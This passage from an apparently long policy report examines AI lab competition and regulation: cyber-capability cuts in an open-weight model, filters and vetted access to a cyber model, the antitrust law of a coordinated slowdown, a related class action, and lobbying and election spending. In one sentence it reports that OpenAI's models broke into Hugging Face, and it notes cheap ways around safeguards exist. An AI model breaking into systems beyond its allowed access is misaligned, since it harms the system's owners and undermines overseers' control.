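| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released version solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. General programming skill probably explains much of its remaining ability, since being good at finding and fixing bugs also helps a model exploit them.

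Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded by its own figures, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the released version does not. But an attacker who wants a stronger free tool can download DeepSeek's model, so the cuts offer little protection unless other open-weight developers make them too.

On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training added. The cuts could therefore affect only the later training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start, so Moonshot's cuts may be easier to undo.

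Giving up some hacking ability seems to have done K3.1 Pro little commercial harm. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A challenger can apparently do this and still compete with the leaders for ordinary programming work.

### Filters, identity checks and weight security

Companies that run a model on their own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models' safeguards "block most cyber work". These safeguards also stop some legitimate work, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found cheap ways around such defenses.

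Strict filters can send customers to open models. When UK and US government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, it helped with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Claude has refused a security professional's legitimate request, that person has a good reason to try Kimi K3.

Lawmakers could still require filters for open models by putting the duty on the cloud companies that run them for customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most users have to rent hardware or pay someone else to run it. A well-equipped criminal group could run its own copy without filters, but the rule would cover most casual misuse and leave the weights available to download.

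Identity checks have similar limits. They let a hosting company ban a user who keeps trying to misuse the model, and they give the police a lead, but criminals can use stolen identities. A small hosting company can pay an outside service to check customers, but nobody can enforce such checks on people who share downloaded copies of the model.

Weight security means protecting a closed model's parameters, or weights, from theft. Thieves who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards or publish it. Good protection requires isolated computers and careful control over which employees can reach the weights, and the costs are partly fixed, so they burden small labs more. If Congress required every frontier developer to keep its weights secret, it would effectively ban open frontier models. A law could avoid that by applying the requirement only to models that developers choose not to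 publish.

### Vetted access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic has gone furthest with vetted access, offering a model's most dangerous abilities only to approved users. It first gave Claude Mythos to a group of organizations that secure the most critical software, through Project Glasswing. After the government restricted access in June 2026, Anthropic restored it for selected organizations with official permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) describes the recipients as "trusted" American organizations.

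In October Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements with a three-level access program. Higher levels have fewer blocks and stricter identity and security checks, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software. Only organizations can apply for the level that permits penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Customers at every level must let Anthropic retain data on their use.

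Vetted access limits misuse better than filters alone, because only people Anthropic has checked can use the unfiltered model. It also gives approved defenders time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally good tool, because open models lag by several months in hacking ability. If defenders use that time well, a later open release does less harm. On this view, vetted access complements open models, as long as it is temporary.

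Anthropic's control over who gets the strongest tools harms competition. If it approves only one of two security firms competing for the same clients, that firm can find flaws its rival misses, and clients will notice. Anthropic may also have to decide whether to approve its own competitors, since it sells Claude Security. A company that does general software work can't get the current version, Mythos 5.2, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

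Anthropic doesn't appear to be using its control to charge more. TrustList gives the same price for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, the public version of the same underlying model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gives up revenue from every customer it turns away. But equal pricing doesn't help a firm that Anthropic has rejected without good reason.

Congress could limit this power without ending vetted access. It could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company. It could also create a single certificate that every lab must accept, so a small security firm would apply only once. The certificate would also let a challenger lab offer vetted access without building its own vetting department.

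A developer can't vet everyone who downloads its model, but it could remove dangerous knowledge before release. Maiwald and colleagues describe research on confining that knowledge to a small set of the model's parameters, which the developer can then delete. An open-weight company could publish the reduced model and run the complete one on its own servers for approved customers. This would let it compete for security work without giving everyone the same ability.

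### Foreign open models and the limits of US law

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November 2026, and anyone who has a copy can share it. Congress could forbid American companies to use or host the model, but a criminal gang could keep running it in another country. The ban would therefore end the model's competition with American labs while leaving it available to the people most likely to misuse it.

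A rule that covered only American open-weight developers would have a similar weakness. Suppose an American company built an open model that solved 80% of the tasks in Moonshot's test. Blocking it would do little to stop attackers, who can already download models that solve 81% and 86%, but it would remove a challenger. Blocking a model that solved 95% would make more sense, because it would delay attackers until a foreign developer caught up.

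Regulators could build this difference into the test for open models. Evaluators would try to fine-tune the safeguards away, as an attacker would, then compare the result with what people can already download. The attacks in the biology experiments cost less than $100 each, so a government laboratory could run similar ones on small models without charging the developer. The largest models would cost more to test. The standard would loosen whenever a foreign company released a more dangerous open model, and Congress could not prevent such releases.

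Governments can at least examine foreign models early. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a joint evaluation by the two institutes from that period. The institutes could not stop the release, but defenders can learn from an early evaluation what to prepare for. In this case, the leading US models were still well ahead of K3 at hacking.

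The United States also has some influence over what foreign companies build next. It restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Miller argues that the restrictions have backfired by driving Beijing to spend billions of dollars on its own chip industry. Even if the restrictions work, they can only slow the development of future models.

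The United States can also influence foreign companies through their access to American customers. Hopkins suggests that US market rules could lead DNA suppliers around the world to adopt screening, because they want to sell to Americans. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as giving away the weights, so Congress could make removing dangerous training data a condition of doing business in the United States. A foreign developer that gives its model away and sells nothing to Americans would have no commercial reason to comply.

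## Should rival labs be allowed to agree to slow down?

In 2026 some of the leading labs asked for permission to agree among themselves to develop AI more slowly. People who fear a catastrophe think such an agreement could allow time to make the models safe, but competitors who jointly hold back their products look like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer.

### From an open letter to a request for a waiver

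After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On July 28, employees of frontier labs published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but didn't call for an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. They included Amodei and staff at venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines, so some people who work for challengers wanted the option too. OpenAI supported the idea as a company and said it hoped the US government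 would lead the work, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei's essay of September 12 went further and called for the slowdown itself. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

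1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

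Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. On September 14, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. A day later, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

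The Trump administration was hostile, and Trump himself rejected a slowdown within days. Constantin reported that Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told labs that wanted to slow down to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion, companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, Law360 reported that the administration had called the request "moat-digging".

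Between those two rebukes, on September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies wanted. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations, and Gold reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, though Congress had not enacted one by September. Law360 says the companies requested a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations might only let labs compare test results, but a broad exemption could let them set one another's pace, which is much closer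 to the cartel Sacks alleges.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them.

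A pact to delay new models looks much like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the pact's details. Under their scheme, labs would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would stop work on similar models until the danger was under control.

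Labs face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. If they sign a contract to stop together, a court could find it illegal per se. Under a middle option, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products. A pause needs firm commitments, verification and penalties to work, but all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

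The labs could still lose under the rule of reason because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to compete for jobs on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defense because Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public. Under that ruling, competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

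The labs make much the same argument when they say that racing one another makes an accident more likely. They could reply that the engineers banned price competition on every project, while a pause could be limited to one dangerous ability and end once the problem was fixed. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to the labs because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But a lab that relied on this and lost would owe triple damages.

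The suspicion that companies might misuse such a pact has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint research program on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The companies settled the case without admitting this.

### Ways to cooperate without an exemption

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several legal routes that already exist or that officials could create without a new kind of law. The table lists these routes, plus standards bodies.

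| Route | What it offers | Would it protect an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | A shared way to write safety tests | No |
| Registered research joint venture | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | No, the law excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Sharing information on cyber threats | An exemption under a 2015 law | No |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of a specific plan in advance | Only from the department itself |
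| New guidelines from the antitrust agencies | A public account of what they would allow | Only from the agencies themselves |
| A law that orders companies to slow down | Protection for companies that obey it | Yes |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Even if the letter is favorable, customers and state attorneys general can sue.

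Guidelines may be easier to get than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. In September 2026 a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

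Standards bodies can also be used to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety standards group with new members, who narrowly voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The steel makers had argued that plastic was a fire hazard. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the leading steel conduit maker was not immune from an antitrust suit. A group of AI labs could similarly write a testing standard that suits closed models and rules out open ones.

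For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed panel of antitrust experts whether labs need special protection before they agree to slow down. It published their answers anonymously. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, though at least one was open to it. The most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help.

The experts disagreed about whether existing law can take safety into account. Several trusted the rule of reason to allow legitimate cooperation. Another objected that the engineers' case arguably forbids weighing safety against competition. If so, the agencies could issue guidelines on which agreements they wouldn't challenge, but the guidelines couldn't make a slowdown pact legal.

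Labs can do a lot of safety work together without agreeing to slow down. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models without needing an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for safety talks that would need no exemption, for use until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Neither position shows that labs could lawfully promise one another to train more slowly.

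Rival labs would need Congress to act before they could legally agree to slow down. Felstead suggests amending the joint-venture law to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, with an expiry date and outside review. Congress could also order frontier developers to stop when a model reaches a certain level of ability, in which case they would not need an agreement with their rivals. Encouragement from the White House would not make such an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for propping up gasoline prices, even though they said federal officials had known of the scheme and approved.

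### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action in federal court in Northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

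Stan explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or inside witnesses. It describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under the engineers' case they may not need to.

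The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Four executives can say publicly that AI is moving too fast without promising one another anything. Lehane's statement is probably the most useful evidence, because it confirms that three of the companies had been working together, but it would help much less if they had only been comparing safety tests. The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies' models became worse or more expensive than they would have been without an agreement, and nobody can observe the models the labs would have released.

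The case may discourage other companies from asking about the law. If a request for permission can be used as evidence of guilt, a cautious lawyer might advise a lab to say nothing. The antitrust agencies could reduce this problem by publishing guidelines, which a lab can follow without asking anyone.

### Who gains if the leaders slow down?

Amodei answered the charge of entrenchment in an August post that The Code archived. He argued that pacing would slow the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", so it would hurt the frontier labs' business. He attributed this design to the July letter, then added that it was at least the version Anthropic prefers.

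The effect of a pact to slow down depends on which labs it covers, as with the growth limits in the SAFE draft. Suppose that models improve by 12 points a year on some scale of ability, and that a challenger is 6 points, or six months, behind the leaders. If a pact slows only the leaders, to 8 points a year, the challenger gains 4 points a year on them and catches up in 18 months. If the pact slows everyone to 8 points a year, the challenger stays 6 points behind, but its lag in time grows from six months to nine.

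The first case probably overstates the challenger's prospects. Followers learn from the leaders' methods and from their models' output, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Once the challenger reached the frontier, it would have to slow down too, so it could match the leaders but not overtake them the way OpenAI and Anthropic once overtook Google. Even in this case, the slowdown would protect incumbents from being displaced, though customers would gain from another equally good supplier.

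In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", although in August he had claimed that pacing hurts the leading labs. Both claims can be true if all the leaders slow down equally, because they would lose ground to the followers but not to each other. An equal slowdown would suit whichever lab is already in front. Karpf puts Anthropic in that position and points out that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

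Axios describes the labs' situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the lab.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

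Lab A gains a point by racing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if they could trust each other to slow down. A binding agreement solves the problem.

The same table describes two companies deciding whether to charge high prices. Both would earn more if they agreed to do so, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements, because customers pay the higher prices. An agreement to slow down could benefit the public by preventing a catastrophe, but it could also raise the labs' profits, as a price cartel does. If four labs each spent $10 billion a year on research computing and agreed to cut that by a fifth, they would save a total of $8 billion a year, and they would keep the savings as long as their customers had no better alternative.

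This is why Ferguson objects to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. A cartel usually fails when newcomers offer a better deal, so an exemption is more dangerous in a market that newcomers can't enter. If the accompanying rules spare challengers, as Anthropic says it wants, a slowdown would expose the leaders to competition from them. Licenses or long waits for approval would protect the leaders from that competition.

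An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese competitors such as Moonshot, which would be among the challengers that gain most. That is a serious drawback for the Trump administration. Amodei combines pacing with strict chip export controls, which would hold these Chinese companies back.

### Anthropic slows down alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that advances AI capabilities.

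Because Anthropic acted alone, its training delay raises little antitrust risk, but it also achieves little. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic had warned in an earlier essay, which Felstead quotes, that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is".

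The estimate supports the labs' claim that no lab can slow the field by acting alone, but it doesn't measure what a joint delay would achieve. The delay also gives challengers a chance to catch up. Pushing Anthropic's next release back by six weeks would equal nearly half of the 93-day gap between the best open-weight model and the leading public models in early December.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier AI development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would largely remove the need for an antitrust waiver, and Congress, rather than the companies, would set the pace.

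## Do company interests explain who wants regulation?

Critics questioned Anthropic's motives long before it called for a slowdown. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a written version of a talk on AI, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). On October 14 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI laws, Pietsch reported.

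Most of the people who joined the argument had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, endorsed Sacks. The chipmaker Nvidia had already accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture against open-source AI (Fortune, August 2025). Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling those chips to China.

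### Anthropic's replies

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had supported SB 53's revenue exemption to protect start-ups, and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. The second argument is weaker than the first, because start-ups that train their own models compete with Anthropic. A rule could eliminate those start-ups without making Anthropic lose any that pay to use Claude.

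The dispute resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called the remark hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it, Kahn reports.

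Baker then wrote, in a post beneath Amodei's reply, that the larger issue was how many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. That shows Amodei has a reputation problem, but not that he made the remark. Even if he did, predicting that your company will dominate is different from planning to use regulation to make it happen.

Amodei's reply was mostly about the rules themselves, which he said Anthropic designs to slow the leading labs and help smaller ones. He also acknowledged that the public is suspicious of the whole industry, writing that people think companies and governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

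### Testing the accusation against three bills

Nobody outside Anthropic can observe its motives, but its actions can be checked against the accusation. An incumbent that wants rules as a barrier to entry would probably support costly rules, resist exemptions for small firms and oppose rules that apply only to the leading companies. The table compares these predictions with what the companies did about two California bills.

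| Bill | What a company seeking a barrier would do | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (costly duties, no exemption based on revenue) | Support it | Asked for changes, then gave tentative support | Opposed it |
| SB 53 (full duties only above $500 million in revenue) | Oppose it, or fight the exemption | Supported it and proposed an early version of the exemption | Did not back it |

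SB 1047 is the better test because it also covered start-ups with very large models. OpenAI, Google and Meta could have supported the bill to burden those start-ups, but they opposed it. So did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that invests in AI start-ups. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was then a challenger.

Anthropic first asked legislators to soften SB 1047's enforcement. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company then sent Governor Newsom a letter tentatively supporting the amended version. Amodei now says the company was "ambivalent" about the bill and objected to its lower financial threshold. A company seeking a barrier to competitors would have wanted the threshold low.

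Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. Its revenue was then about $7 billion a year, 14 times the law's threshold, so the law it supported applied to it and exempted nearly every start-up. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. The three other companies' failure to back SB 53 fits the prediction that incumbents will oppose rules that bind only the leaders. But a general dislike of regulation would also explain it, and would explain why the same three companies opposed SB 1047.

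Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over its large rivals from SB 53. It already published safety policies of the kind the law requires, so complying took little extra work, while a large rival with weaker practices had more to do. A rule can therefore raise costs for an incumbent's biggest competitors even if it exempts every small company. The advantage was probably slight here, because the law's duties and penalties are light.

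The debate over New York's RAISE Act was similar. In June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark criticized the bill, partly because its fines could hurt smaller companies. After Governor Hochul agreed to bring it closer to California's law, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it, while still asking for a federal standard. Neither company seemed to want the harsher version as a way to keep challengers out.

### How positions shifted by mid-2026

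In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier, most of the industry had still been pushing to preempt all state regulation.

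OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. Altman asked for licenses in 2023 but said in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By 2026 the company was proposing compulsory evaluations with a deadline. OpenAI was a market leader throughout, so its interest as an incumbent can't explain these reversals by itself. The political mood also changed, as did the evidence of danger, which now includes the break-in by OpenAI's own models.

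Anthropic's change is harder to interpret. In 2025 it asked only for transparency rules, but in June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block models. His proposal came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that Amodei says demonstrated the cyber risk, and after the company's annual revenue pace had risen from $7 billion to $47 billion in about seven months. Asking for stricter rules at that moment could have been a response to new evidence or a way to protect a new lead.

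Some of Anthropic's other requests fit the accusation better than its support for state laws does. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for strict export controls on chips as well as transparency standards. Export controls would hold back Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make the strongest open-weight competitors to Claude. Amodei defends the controls on national security grounds and says Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. The October 2026 draft bill could also burden challengers because its compute threshold is a tenth of the states', although its easy audits would help them.

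### Spending on lobbyists

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table shows the totals for five of them in the first half of 2026. The figures for Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI come from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The Meta figure is an estimate based on *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), which reports that Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, 15% less than in the first.

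| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | About $13 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million |

Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled in a year and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, but Meta still spent more than twice as much as both together. These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's $1.97 million in the second quarter was less than 0.02% of its revenue.

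Lobbying spending kept rising over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO, a government watchdog group, seems to count some spending that Stan leaves out, so their totals aren't comparable. Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

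The totals show how much companies spend on lobbying, but not what they ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic listed copyright, cloud computing, defense procurement and cybersecurity among their lobbying subjects. A single total would count money spent seeking a Pentagon contract together with any spent opposing a safety bill.

### Two super PAC networks

Election spending is more revealing because the donors have chosen sides. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

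Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, while its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's biggest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

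Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, but a restricted gift can still free a group's other money for campaigning.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors behind many start-ups fund the same campaign for lighter rules. If strict rules protected incumbents from start-ups, we would expect them to be on opposite sides. Brockman's donations are personal and may not reflect OpenAI's policy, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that leading labs in general want regulation to protect them from competition.

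Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races, by a count that Stan cites. Groups favoring safety rules spent more than their opponents early on, with nearly $28 million by late June compared with $22 million, according to Rogelberg. Those figures contradict one safety advocate's complaint, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money" is against regulation.

### The New York primary

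The networks' biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against one candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, and Rogelberg puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million. They also report that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

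Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result was hardly a victory for opponents of AI safety laws. He told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He also had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result shows little about what the AI money achieved.

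The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But a super PAC can also spend to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Public First's message was that such politicians can count on its support. A legislator in another state who saw the $8 million campaign might decide to leave AI alone, and that decision would not show up in any election result.

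The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their largest sum on a competitive race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who then lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

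### Capture that weakens the rules

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry is buying favorable policy. It counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and leading individuals to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center, which campaigns for limits on such spending, compares the AI companies to cryptocurrency firms, which spent heavily on elections to avoid strict oversight. The total includes both Anthropic's donations in support of regulation and Andreessen's donations against much of it.

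The most systematic study of industry influence on AI rules comes from the AI Accountability Lab, where Abeba Birhane and co-authors drew up their list of 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and playing down risks. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, sampled from 181 that met the researchers' criteria.

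Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and kept only the mechanisms both accepted, which produced the final count of 249 instances. The low initial agreement suggests that another team could have reached quite a different number.

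The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the expert-selected articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Lobbying could still be common, since much of it happens in private and is never reported.

The arguments the researchers recorded are more useful here. About half the articles contained a justification for industry influence, and the researchers sorted the justifications into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that rules are needless red tape (15%). Others included national competition and the claim that lawmakers don't understand the technology. None of the 11 was that AI is so dangerous that the government must regulate it strictly.

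This is only modest evidence against the idea that fear is the industry's main lobbying tool, because the articles predate Sacks's accusation and the 2026 debate over approval. Researchers who see capture mainly as a threat to public protections may also be less likely to notice a company using strict rules against competitors. Still, the pattern is consistent with the companies' record on SB 1047 and with the expert interviews in which Wei and colleagues found more worry about weak rules than strict ones. Capture that weakens rules could also entrench incumbents, for example if lobbyists persuaded officials not to enforce competition law.

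### Does a selfish motive make a warning false?

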